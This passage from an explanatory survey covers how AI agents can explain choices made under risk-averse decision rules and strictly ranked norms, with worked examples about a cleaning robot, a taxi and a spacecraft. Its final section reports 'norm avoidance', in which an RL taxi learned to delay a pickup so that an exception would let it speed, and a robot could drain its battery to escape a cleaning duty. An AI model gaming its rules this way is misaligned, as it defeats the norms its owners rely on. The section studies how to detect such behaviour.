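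Participants only rated their own understanding, whereas those in the route study had to use it. The researchers later cautioned that the three versions shared the same algorithm and differed mainly in wording. The test therefore supports putting norms into plain English, but it does not show that comparing real and imagined events helps.

### Comparing two sets of possible futures

In the shop, every action has only one possible result, so there is one actual course of events and one best alternative. With the broken glass, the alternative has many possible courses. Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't wait before vacuuming. If the robot described the most likely course, in which nobody walks in, it would seem to have had no good reason to hurry. If it described the worst one, the owner would think the robot had prevented an injury that was certain to happen.

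The robot's own plan could also have gone many ways. When the robot goes to warn the person, there is a 20 per cent chance that the call ends before the robot arrives. In that case the robot does not interrupt the call, although it had accepted an 80 per cent chance of doing so. A comparison with only what actually happened would make the robot look more considerate than it was.

Keeping the person's movements the same in both courses, to make the comparison fair, can make vacuuming look like a mistake even though the robot could not have known what the person would do. For example, if the person stayed in Room 2 all evening, leaving the glass would have broken only the cleaning norm.

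Kasenberg and colleagues had still not solved this problem in 2020. They cite Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things, in which he concluded that "probabilities probably don't matter". This may be true of many everyday explanations, but the cleaning robot's reason for vacuuming is a probability, the chance that someone will walk in.

Sukkerd and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing averages, so their method works when outcomes depend on chance, but it reduces all the possible futures on each side of the comparison to one expected number. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024) keep the probabilities visible in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*. The user states conditions that a plan should meet, such as at least a 75 per cent chance of avoiding storms or an expected flight time of at most 5 units. The program then reports which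 combinations of conditions no plan can meet.

In their example, an aircraft moving on a grid should avoid both storms and heavy traffic, but each move has a one-in-five chance of drifting off course. The plan with the best chance of avoiding storms, about 0.78, has only a 0.168 chance of avoiding traffic. Another plan has a 0.752 chance of avoiding storms and a 0.36 chance of avoiding traffic. Accepting a slightly higher risk of storms therefore more than doubles the chance of avoiding traffic.

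For the first glass scenario, such a program would report that, unless the robot picks its actions at random, no plan has both a chance of injury below 12.5 per cent and a chance of damage below 100 per cent. If the robot waits one step, the chance of injury is already 12.5 per cent, and if it vacuums immediately, it is certain to damage itself. The robot can give this explanation without choosing one possible future to represent the rest.

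The drawback is the amount of computation required. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that checking whether a plan can meet two or more such conditions is harder than finding an optimal plan, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. Their experiments tested whether a computer can produce the explanations with limited time and memory, not whether people understand them.

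### Explaining a whole set of plans

A planner can compute many Pareto-optimal plans and let a person choose, instead of justifying a single plan. There may be far too many plans to read through, so in *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) sort them into groups and suggest showing people without technical knowledge one representative plan from each.

They group plans by behaviour as well as by expected results, because plans with similar results can differ in important ways. For example, two plans for managing water may have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. They represent a plan's behaviour by the five states in which its choice of action matters most. In a motorway driving simulation with 12 plans, the groups based on behaviour mostly had little in common with those based on results. Three of the plans were fast and scored alike,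 but two overtook freely while the third kept well back from the car in front.

This is also a problem for explanations that contrast two plans only by their expected results. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika et al., 2026) illustrates it with a simulated submarine that looks for treasure and tries to reach it quickly. Some of its best plans go in different directions, left or right, but have almost the same expected results. If the left side were foreign waters that the submarine must not enter, and the reward did not include this rule, the expected results would not show that going left breaks it.

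Mone and colleagues' program flags pairs of plans that score alike but lead to very different behavior. A person then has to decide whether the difference matters. Similarly, suppose the cleaning robot could reach the glass through either the hall or a room where a baby is asleep. If it had no norm about babies, a list of violations would show no difference between the two routes.

Another approach looks for the habits behind a trade-off. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, do this in five steps:

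1. They record a trained agent acting under a given set of weights.
2. They cut the recordings into segments of 20 steps, and a neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers.
3. They group similar segments into clusters.
4. They train one new policy on all the recordings, and further policies that each leave out one cluster.
5. They compare the rewards of these policies to see what each cluster contributes.

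One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns rewards for speed and for saving energy. With equal weights, leaving out a cluster of small, slow hops raised the reward for speed from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the reward for saving energy from 2,129 to 1,813. The hops therefore saved energy at the expense of speed. (The paper's discussion section states the reverse, but its table and its description of the movements agree on this.)

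The comparison is inexact because the policy trained on all the recordings is only a copy of the original agent. It earned 1,781 for speed, while the original earned 1,975. When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one cluster made little difference.

TREX may help a developer see which behaviour drives a trade-off, but a lay onlooker would learn very little from it. Someone has to watch the clips to work out what a cluster means. Even then, the result describes the robot's behaviour over many runs and doesn't explain why it chose as it did on one occasion or what it would otherwise have done. It might show that driving over to the person helps prevent injuries in general, but the owner would still not know why the robot interrupted that particular call. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives finer detail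 by measuring how individual runs influence learning under different weights, but this is also mainly useful to developers.

Rajapakse and colleagues checked the clusters by watching the clips themselves and did not test them with users. Summaries of policies can help people in other settings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about teams of agents. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with a new kind of summary and 3.1 with a simpler one.

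## How can a choice made to avoid the worst outcomes be explained?

Suppose a robot must choose between a minor violation that is certain to happen and has a penalty of 10 points, and a 5 per cent chance of a violation with a penalty of 100. The gamble has an expected penalty of 5, so a planner that minimises the average penalty takes it. Many people would accept the minor violation to be safe, and a designer may want the robot to do the same. The robot then needs a rule that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Component values are averages, so they cannot explain the choices the robot makes under such a rule.

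### Three rules that look beyond the average

The tail average, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, is the average cost over a stated worst share of outcomes. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, gives a formula for financial losses that works equally well for violation costs:

tail average = (1/q) × ∫ C(u) du, for u from 1 − q to 1

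Here q is the share of worst futures being averaged, such as 0.05, and C(u) is the cost that the robot stays at or below in a fraction u of its possible futures. In the gamble, the serious violation occurs in exactly the worst 5 per cent of futures, so the tail average at q = 0.05 is 100. The certain violation has a tail average of 10, so the robot accepts it. It would do the same for any q below 0.5. At q = 0.5, the gamble's tail average falls to 5/0.5 = 10, equal to that of the certain violation.

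A mean-variance rule adds a penalty for spread:

score = E[C] + λ Var[C]

The designer chooses λ, and the robot picks the option with the lowest score. The gamble has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475, so the robot picks the certain violation if λ is above 5/475, or about 0.0105. If the numbers were rewards instead of costs, the robot would maximize the mean minus λ times the variance.

Variance also counts unusually good outcomes against an option, which can lead the robot to make choices that would be hard to justify to an owner. Suppose one option has a certain cost of 10 and another has an equal chance of costing 10 or 0. The second option can never cost more than the first, but its variance is 25, so with λ = 0.3 its score is 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 12.5, and the robot chooses the certain cost of 10.

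Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a third rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ:

REU = u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n

Here pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, after multiplying it by the risk function r applied to the probability of getting it. This function rises from 0 to 1 and represents the decision-maker's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², improvements that happen in only some cases count for less, so the decision-maker is cautious. With costs as negative utilities, the gamble is worth −100 + 100 × r(0.95).

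| Rule | Certain violation | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 5 | Gamble |
| Worst-5% average | 10 | 100 | Certain violation |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.02 | 10 | 14.5 | Certain violation |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = √p | 10 | 2.53 | Gamble |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 10 | 9.75 | Gamble |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p³ | 10 | 14.26 | Certain violation |

A robot with r(p) = p² is risk-averse but still takes the gamble, which it values a quarter of a point above the alternative. A robot therefore can't explain its choice just by saying that it is risk-averse, because the choice depends on how risk-averse it is. Buchak gives a similar example of a person choosing between a stable job worth 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up is worth 4.01 on average, but 3.10 with r(p) = p² and 4.88 with r(p) = √p.

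Buchak's formula gives the tail average if r stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − q and then rises in a straight line to 1. Buchak does not allow such a function. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that r must increase everywhere so that an improvement in any possible outcome counts for something. The tail average lacks this property. If the gamble also led to a violation with a penalty of 50 in the other 95 per cent of futures, its worst-5% average would still be 100, and a robot using only that figure would rate the two gambles equally.

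### Why the norms' figures no longer add up

Component values add up to the total, but the norms' separate tail averages usually do not. Suppose one norm's violation costs 100, another's costs 40, and each has a 5 per cent chance of happening:

| | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of each norm | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| Worst-5% average of each norm by itself | 100 and 40 | 100 and 40 | 100 and 40 |
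| Worst-5% average of the total | 100 | 102 | 140 |

If the violations never happen together, the worst 5 per cent of futures contain only the one with the higher cost. If they always happen together, every one of these futures has a cost of 140. The figures for the separate norms are the same in all three columns, so they aren't enough to calculate the total. A robot that minimised the tail average would prefer a plan in which the violations never coincide to one in which they always do, but a chart of the separate figures would look the same for both.

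The sum of the separate tail averages can be higher than the tail average of the total, but never lower. Tasche lists this among the basic properties of the measure, and banks value it because spreading investments then cannot make the measured risk worse.

### Each norm's part in the worst outcomes

The remedy is to look at the same set of bad futures for every norm. The robot first finds the worst 5 per cent of futures by total cost, and then averages each norm's cost within them:

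contribution of norm c = E[cost of norm c, given that the total is in the worst 5%]

These contributions are ordinary averages over the same set of futures, so they add up to the tail average of the total. In the example, the contributions are 100 and 0 if the violations never coincide, 100 and 2 if they are independent, and 100 and 40 if they always coincide.

The rule comes from finance, where a bank sets aside capital against large losses and wants to know how much of that capital each business unit is responsible for. Tasche derived the rule in 1999 by asking how fast the bank's total risk grows as a unit grows. If doubling every position doubles the risk, Euler's theorem guarantees that these rates add up to the total risk, so the method is called Euler allocation. Others reached the same rule from game theory and from a set of axioms, including that no unit's contribution may exceed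 its risk on its own.

For a robot, the growth rate describes how the tail average changes with a norm's weight. Raising the weight by 1 per cent raises the tail average by 1 per cent of that norm's contribution. When the two violations never coincide, the norm with a weight of 40 contributes nothing to the tail average, so a small change to its weight has no effect. But if its weight rose above 100, violations of that norm would make up all of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

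A more obvious method is to remove one norm and see how much the tail average falls. In the case where the violations never coincide, removing the norm whose violation counts for 100 points leaves a tail average of 40, a fall of 60. Removing the other norm changes nothing, so the two falls account for only 60 of the 100 points. Tasche shows that the falls can add up to less than the total but never more.

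Tasche's derivation assumes that losses vary smoothly, but a robot's violation costs usually take a few fixed values. Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, handle this by splitting the outcomes on the boundary. If both violations cost 100 and never occurred together, half of the futures with each violation would belong to the worst 5 per cent, and each violation would contribute 50.

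Mohammed and Furman also compare this division with an alternative that averages each part's *share* of the loss. For example, half of the worst 10 per cent of futures might contain only a violation with a loss of 100, and the other half only a violation of another norm with a loss of 40. The norms then contribute 50 and 20 to the tail average, so the first accounts for 71 per cent of it. But its average share is 50 per cent, because it is responsible for all of the loss in half the futures and none in the rest. Average shares would suit an owner who wants to know which norm is usually involved when things go badly. To explain a choice, the robot needs the contributions, because they add up to the number it compared.

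The same idea works for the other two rules. Easwaran rewrites Buchak's formula so that every outcome has its own decision weight. Applying these weights to each norm's costs gives parts that add up to the total. With r(p) = p², the norm that costs 100 contributes 9.75 whether or not the violations coincide. The other norm contributes 3.70 if the violations never coincide and 3.90 if they always do. For the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, Tasche calculates each part's contribution by dividing its covariance with the total by the total's standard deviation.

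### A warned person who forgets

In both versions of the broken glass scenario, a robot that minimised the average penalty over the worst 5 per cent of futures would do the same as one that minimised the plain average. Warning the person, for instance, incurs a penalty of at most 104.95 points, while vacuuming always incurs 200. The two robots would differ if there were a 0.1 per cent chance that the person forgot the warning and stepped on the glass. This would add 40 points to the average penalty for warning, bringing it to 143.96, so the robot that minimises the plain average would still warn the person. But one in fifty of the worst 5 per cent of futures would include an injury, which would add 800 points to their average and bring it to about 905. The robot that minimises that average would therefore vacuum the glass and damage itself.

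These are the bars for vacuuming rather than warning, leaving aside the discount on the injury:

| | Cleaning | Damage | Injury | Interrupting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over all futures | +100 | −200 | +40 | +3.96 | −56.04 |
| Contributions within the worst 5% | +100 | −200 | +800 | +4.93 | +704.93 |

If the robot showed its owner the usual component values, they would suggest that it had chosen the worse option. The contributions give the real reason. They are also easy to misread:

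- The injury bar of 800 is still a probability multiplied by a severity, 2 per cent of 40,000, and the 2 per cent applies only within the worst futures. The chance of an injury overall is 0.1 per cent.
- A contribution of zero does not mean that a violation is impossible. When the violations costing 100 and 40 never coincide, the one costing 40 has a contribution of zero and is exactly as likely as the other.
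- Each action has its own worst futures. Some of the worst futures for warning include an injury, while vacuuming costs 200 in every future, so a bar does not compare what the two actions would have led to in the same circumstances.

The robot should therefore report the chance of each violation over all futures next to the contributions.

### Learning the whole distribution

To calculate a tail average, the robot needs the distribution of the total cost. If it has a model of its world, it can simulate 10,000 futures, sort them by cost and average each norm's cost over the worst 500. In the example of the forgotten warning, only about 10 of these would include an injury, so chance alone would typically move the injury contribution by about 250 points in either direction. Tasche reports that such estimates were very volatile in finance too, and mentions importance sampling as a way to steady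 them. This method simulates the rare, costly cases more often than they would occur and then gives each one less weight.

A robot without a model can use distributional reinforcement learning, which learns each action's return distribution, or how likely each possible total reward is after that action. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) uses a common version. For each action, a neural network gives 200 estimates at evenly spaced points of the distribution, from worst to best. The average of all 200 is the usual action value, and the average of the lowest ten is the tail average for the worst 5 per cent.

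To explain such a choice, the robot has to learn the joint distribution of all the norms' costs. The distribution of the total cost does not show which norms contribute to the worst outcomes, and separate distributions for each norm do not show whether violations happen together. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, the 2021 paper that also discusses RD², describes a method for learning the joint distribution of several types of reward.

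Abdin's planner, from October 2026, chooses which satellites or pieces of debris a simulated spacecraft should inspect. The spacecraft has 25 days and usually cannot reach all its targets. Each has a value between 1 and 4. Some inspections are risky, for example because the target is tumbling. A risky inspection earns a bonus of 2.5 if it succeeds, but it fails with probability 0.15 and then costs 8. The planner ranks targets by the mean return minus λ times its variance. Abdin tested three settings on the same 4,000 simulated missions, counting a mission as lost if its total return was below zero:

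| λ | Mean return | Variance | Chance of mission loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5% |

The most cautious setting reduced the chance of a loss by about 40 per cent and the mean return by about a quarter. For example, if a target's value is 2.5, a risky inspection has an expected return of 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 8 = 3.05, compared with 2.5 for a safe inspection of a similar target. But the risky inspection's variance is about 21.5, so with λ = 0.1 its score falls to 0.9 and the planner chooses the safe inspection, other things being equal. An operator could understand this choice if the planner reported that it gave up 0.55 points of expected return to avoid a 15 per cent chance of losing 8, which would be much more informative than the score of 0.9.

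Variance is not a good figure to show an operator either, because two policies can have almost the same variance and still differ considerably in how often they end badly. Abdin also calculated the plans with the highest possible mean return at each level of variance. At a variance of 20.5, close to that of the most cautious planner, these plans had an 11.6 per cent chance of mission loss, compared with the planner's 7.5 per cent.

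Few systems seem to explain risk-averse choices to users, though some recent ones explain safety in related ways. *xSRL* (2024) trains a separate estimate of future safety costs alongside the value of the task, and marks whether safety or the task drove each action. That would tell the owner that the robot vacuumed for safety, but not that it based the choice on the worst 5 per cent of its possible futures, because the safety estimate is an expected discounted sum. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses example cases and small decision trees to explain a shield, a component that stops an agent from taking unsafe actions. These show the risks of an action and what could follow from it. A study of whether people understand these explanations is still to come.

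### One occasion or many

The order of the calculation also matters for other ways of judging results in which an owner's satisfaction is not simply a weighted sum of violations. A planner can average the possible results and then apply the owner's utility function, which is called scalarised expected returns (SER), or apply the utility function to each possible result and then average, which is called expected scalarised returns (ESR).

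Roijers and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rewards. Suppose one action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chances, another always leads to (1, 1), and the utility is the product of the two rewards. The first action's average result is (1.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 2.25, more than the second action's 1. But each of its possible results has a utility of 0, so an agent that acts only once is certain to do worse with the first action.

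The choice between the approaches depends on whether results accumulate for the same person. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of a commuter with a flexible employer. Early days can make up for late ones, so it makes sense to average the results before applying the utility function. For a patient who can choose a treatment only once, it makes sense to calculate the utility of each possible result before averaging. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also recommends this order for choices made only once, and notes that most research averages the results first. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds the option of applying the utility function to each reward. All three approaches agree if the utility function is linear, as it is for the original cleaning robot.

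A robot that faces broken glass once in a given home is closer to the patient's situation, so it should evaluate each possible future as a whole. Otherwise it cannot account for violations that occur together. For example, suppose two plans carry the same risk of damage and the same risk of injury, but in the first a single accident would cause both, while in the second each would come from a separate accident. An owner who mainly wants an evening in which nothing goes wrong would prefer the first plan, but any rule that averages each violation across futures first must rank the two equally.

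*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats this as one case of the general question of whether to measure the risk of each objective and then combine the results, or to combine the objectives first. If two violations carry penalties of 100 and 40, adding their separate worst cases gives 140, while taking the worst case of their combined penalty gives 100 when the violations never occur together. Only the second figure is a possible outcome, because a total of 140 would require both violations to occur.

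### Should a robot be cautious at all?

An owner who learns that the robot damaged itself to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of injury may reasonably ask why it was so cautious. Defenders of expected utility argue that the average already accounts for bad outcomes, because worse outcomes have lower utility. If a violation deserves more attention, they say, the designer should raise its weight rather than change the decision rule. In the opening example, a weight above 200 for the serious violation would make the averaging robot choose the minor violation too.

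Severity and caution are different reasons for a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it just as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Robots that differ in the same way behave differently once nothing is uncertain. Suppose a robot must commit either the serious violation or another violation with a weight of 150. A robot that gives the serious violation a weight of 201 commits the other one, while a robot that keeps the weight at 100 and minimises the tail average commits the serious one. To explain a cautious choice, a robot therefore has to report its norm weights separately from its attitude to risk.

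Some common preferences do not fit expected utility. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.10 × u($5m) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. Buchak's rule allows both preferences. Defenders of expected utility can answer that the 1 per cent chance of nothing also brings regret, which the utilities should include.

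Philosophers' most discussed objection to cautious rules is that they can make people, and also robots, inconsistent over time. Suppose that in the morning there is a 5 per cent chance that the robot will face the opening choice that day, and that otherwise nothing will go wrong. The worst 5 per cent of futures are then those in which the choice comes up. The minor violation costs 10 in all of them, while the gamble costs 5 on average, so the robot plans to gamble. If the choice does come up, the robot considers only the worst 5 per cent of the futures that can still follow. The gamble costs 100 on average in those, so the robot switches to the minor violation. An owner who had read the morning's plan would think that the robot had broken it. Abdin notes that mean-variance rules have a similar problem, and applies the criterion afresh at every decision. A robot that does this should state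 when it made the calculation.

Buchak argues that none of the arguments for expected utility show that caution is irrational. Caution is also common, at least in experiments. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites a well-known series of choices between lotteries in which 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse and only 13 to 29 per cent were neutral. However, people's attitudes to risk vary with the situation and with how researchers measure them, so asking an owner a few questions would be a weak basis for choosing r. Even a reliable answer about money might not apply to injuries.

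The case for caution also depends on whose point of view the robot represents. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) argues that a machine acting for an individual user should be able to share that person's caution. A manufacturer or regulator, by contrast, is responsible for many similar choices, and risk neutrality almost certainly gives better results overall. Suppose 10,000 robots each face the opening choice once. If all of them commit the minor violation, the total penalty is 100,000. If all of them gamble and the accidents are independent, the total will very probably be between 45,000 and 55,000. But about 500 households will suffer the serious violation, and the better outcomes for the other 9,500 do not compensate them.

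Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss three views on whose attitude should prevail, which they also take from Thoma. The robot might be required to defer to the person it acts for, free to use any reasonable attitude, or required to meet a fixed standard. They find deference most plausible when an AI system represents its user, such as an assistant sending emails in the user's name. They leave the question open for systems that are more like tools. A vacuum cleaner is closer to a tool, and the person who might step on the glass may be a visitor whose attitude nobody has asked about. For people whose attitudes are unknown, Clatterbuck and colleagues cite another of Buchak's arguments, that one should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude.

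## How can strictly ranked or capped norms be explained?

Even a cautious robot that minimises a tail average trades norms against each other, accepting some chance of an injury if that prevents enough dirt or damage. Someone who thinks that no amount of tidiness justifies hurting a person may want to rule out such trades. A designer can do this by ranking the norms strictly, so that the robot considers a lower norm only when its options tie on all the higher ones. A milder measure is to cap the chance of a violation and let the robot pursue its other aims within that limit.

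A strict ranking is also known as a lexicographic order, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Let N₁ to Nₙ be the expected counts of violations, from the highest norm to the lowest. Option a beats option b if, for some k,

N₁(a) = N₁(b), …, Nₖ₋₁(a) = Nₖ₋₁(b), and Nₖ(a) < Nₖ(b)

Suppose the cleaning robot ranks injury first, followed by damage, cleaning and interrupting. It makes the same choices about the broken glass as the robot with weights. If it cannot warn the person, it vacuums. If it can, warning and vacuuming tie on injury, so it compares them on damage and gives the warning. The two robots can choose differently if a warned person might forget and step on the glass. The robot with weights tolerates a chance of up to 0.24 per cent, but the strictly ranked robot vacuums if there is any chance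 at all.

### Why weights cannot replace a ranking

For one fixed set of options, a large enough weight has the same effect as a ranking. But no finite weight works for every choice a robot might face. If injury has a weight of 40,000, the 100 points for a permanently dirty room outweigh any increase in the chance of injury below 0.25 per cent. A weight of 40 million lowers that limit to 0.00025 per cent, but a finite weight can't lower it to zero.

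Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace this to the continuity axiom, which requires that if option p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Continuity is one of four conditions under which maximising the expected value of a single number can represent someone's preferences. The other three are completeness (any two options can be compared), transitivity (if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r) and independence (mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better).

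For the robot with strictly ranked norms, a gamble between a clean room (p) and an injury (r) is worse than a dirty room (q) if it carries any chance of injury, and better if it carries none. No gamble is exactly as good as the dirty room, so continuity fails.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. The theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of two numbers by adding an axiom they call Safety First, under which some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, the first number represents the chance of staying safe, and the second ranks plans that are equally safe.

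In their example, an agent moves for four steps on a small grid. Leaving certain cells carries a 0.1 probability of disaster, and other cells give a reward. From one starting cell, the agent goes left because it is safer, even though there is a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward. Someone who saw only the rewards would find the two choices inconsistent.

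### Explaining a choice without a total

A robot with strictly ranked norms can still compute the difference between two actions on every norm, but the sum of these differences no longer determines its choice. It should show the differences as bars in order of rank and highlight the first nonzero bar, because the actions tied on every higher-ranked norm and the lower-ranked norms had no influence.

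This can make explanations simpler. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, describes a self-driving taxi that learns one value for violations and another for reward, and puts violations first. In this example, a customer is waiting nearby, the speed limit is 50 km/h and the taxi must not stop on the road:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
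|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

The taxi discards the first and last actions because of their violations, then picks the remaining action with the higher reward. An explanation can follow the same steps by saying that stopping here or driving at 70 would break a rule, and that driving at 50 gets to the customer sooner than driving at 30. The listener does not need to know any weights or do arithmetic.

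Such an explanation is less satisfactory when the deciding difference is tiny. Suppose the cleaning robot has these two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of injury | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| Damage to the robot | None | Certain |
| State of the room | Clean | Dirty for ever |
| Interrupted phone call | No | Certain |

The strictly ranked robot chooses plan B. With the original weights, plan B's advantage on injury would be worth 4 points and its disadvantages 305, so the robot would choose plan A. It would choose plan B only if the weight for injury exceeded 3,050,000.

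If the owner asks why the robot wrecked itself, the answer "injury comes first" states the rule correctly, but the owner would probably take it to mean that plan A was dangerous and plan B was safe. In 10,000 such situations, plan A would lead to about 100 injuries and plan B to about 99. An adequate answer has to give both risks and list what the robot sacrificed to reduce the risk. The owner can then object to the ranking, which may well be the real problem. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

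The difference may also be an error. To tell a risk of 1.00 per cent from one of 0.99 per cent by simulation, the robot would typically need several million independent runs of each plan. With fewer runs, chance could decide which plan looks safer. The robot could then damage itself without lowering the risk, while truthfully reporting that its estimates favoured plan B.

The lower bars also need care because the robot's preferences do not determine how long the damage bar should be when the options differ on injury. By Hausner's theorem, a designer could add seven times the injury utility to the damage utility without changing any of those preferences, since damage matters only when the injury utilities are equal. The robot can avoid this problem by showing expected counts or chances of violations, which do not depend on the designer's choice of utilities.

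### Treating small differences as ties

The usual remedy for tiny differences is slack, a margin within which the robot treats options as tied. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib built slack into a planning method in 2015. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), their planner allows a specified loss on higher objectives when it pursues lower ones, and the ranking can change from state to state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also allows a small slack at each level of the ranking.

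Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use slack in learning. At each level i of the ranking, their algorithm keeps an action a if

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a′) − τ

Here τ is the slack, and the maximum is over the actions that remain after the higher levels. Some slack is necessary because learned values almost never tie exactly. Two equally good actions might have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, and a strict rule would discard the second regardless of the lower norms.

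The algorithm is guaranteed to find a strictly optimal policy only if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, which designers usually can't know in advance. For a larger τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that, once learning has settled, the loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ), or 100τ when γ = 0.99. Because the robot can use the slack again at every step, a slack of 0.001 expected injuries per decision could add up to 0.1 expected injuries over the whole run, so giving an owner only the per-decision figure would be misleading.

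Alcaraz uses slack for a different purpose, to make the agent less rigid. In one example, three actions have these values:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent chooses a. With a slack of 0.3, actions a and c tie on violations, so the agent chooses c for its reward. Alcaraz also tested two taxis on a grid where a shortcut led across forbidden pavement. The strict taxi avoided the shortcut, while the taxi with a slack of one violation took it and earned a higher reward.

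Slack has an awkward side effect, because small differences can add up along a chain of options. Suppose the cleaning robot has a slack of 0.3 percentage points on injury and these three plans:

| Plan | Chance of injury | Penalty for dirt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 30 |
| B | 1.2% | 20 |
| C | 1.4% | 10 |

A and B tie on injury, and B leaves less dirt, so B wins. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.4 points on injury, so A beats C. Each plan beats one of the others and loses to the third, so pairwise comparisons cannot rank them.

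The robot can still choose if it measures the slack from the safest plan available, as Skalse and colleagues and Alcaraz do. With all three plans available, it discards C for being more than 0.3 points riskier than A, and then prefers B to A for cleanliness. If the owner asks why it did not choose C, a chart comparing B with C would not help, because the robot would choose C if A were not available. The true answer has to mention A, which the robot also rejected.

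Alcaraz suggests setting the slack to a share of the range between the best and worst actions, for example 10 per cent. This makes the agent's choices harder to explain, because they can then depend on an action that nobody would take. In the table with actions a, b and c, the slack would be 0.1 and the agent would choose a. Adding a fourth action with ten expected violations and a low reward would raise the slack to 1, and the agent would choose b, breaking a norm.

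A fixed threshold avoids both problems. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as a level beyond which further improvement on an objective brings no benefit. If the robot treated every chance of injury up to 1.3 per cent as good enough, plans A and B would tie and both would rank above C, whatever other plans were available. The explanation would be easy to follow, but someone would have to justify setting the threshold at 1.3 per cent and ignoring all differences below it.

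### Norms that the agent makes inapplicable

An agent that puts norms before reward has a strong incentive to look for exceptions. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi simulation, the taxi may speed in the evening if it is running late with a passenger on board, and waiting carries no penalty before the pickup. The agent learned to delay the pickup until evening so that it could speed afterwards. It violated no norms, so an explanation based on violations would show nothing wrong.

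Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A cleaning robot could do the same if its duty to clean did not apply when its battery was low: it could drive around until the battery ran down and then sit in the dock beside a dirty floor. To expose such behaviour, Alcaraz records compliance and exceptions separately. C is −1 if the agent does not do what the norm requires and 0 otherwise. D is −1 if an exception applies, which Alcaraz describes as the norm being defeated, and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is then

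V = min(0, C − D)

For example, suppose a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule:

| Behaviour | Compliance C | Exception D | Violation V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time and keep to the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until late, then speed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Speed without being late | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the first two columns distinguish the first tram from the second. They don't show who caused the exception, however, and a tram that is late because of a breakdown has done nothing wrong. Alcaraz therefore learns a value for each action's effect on D and holds the agent responsible for an exception if another action would have made it less likely.

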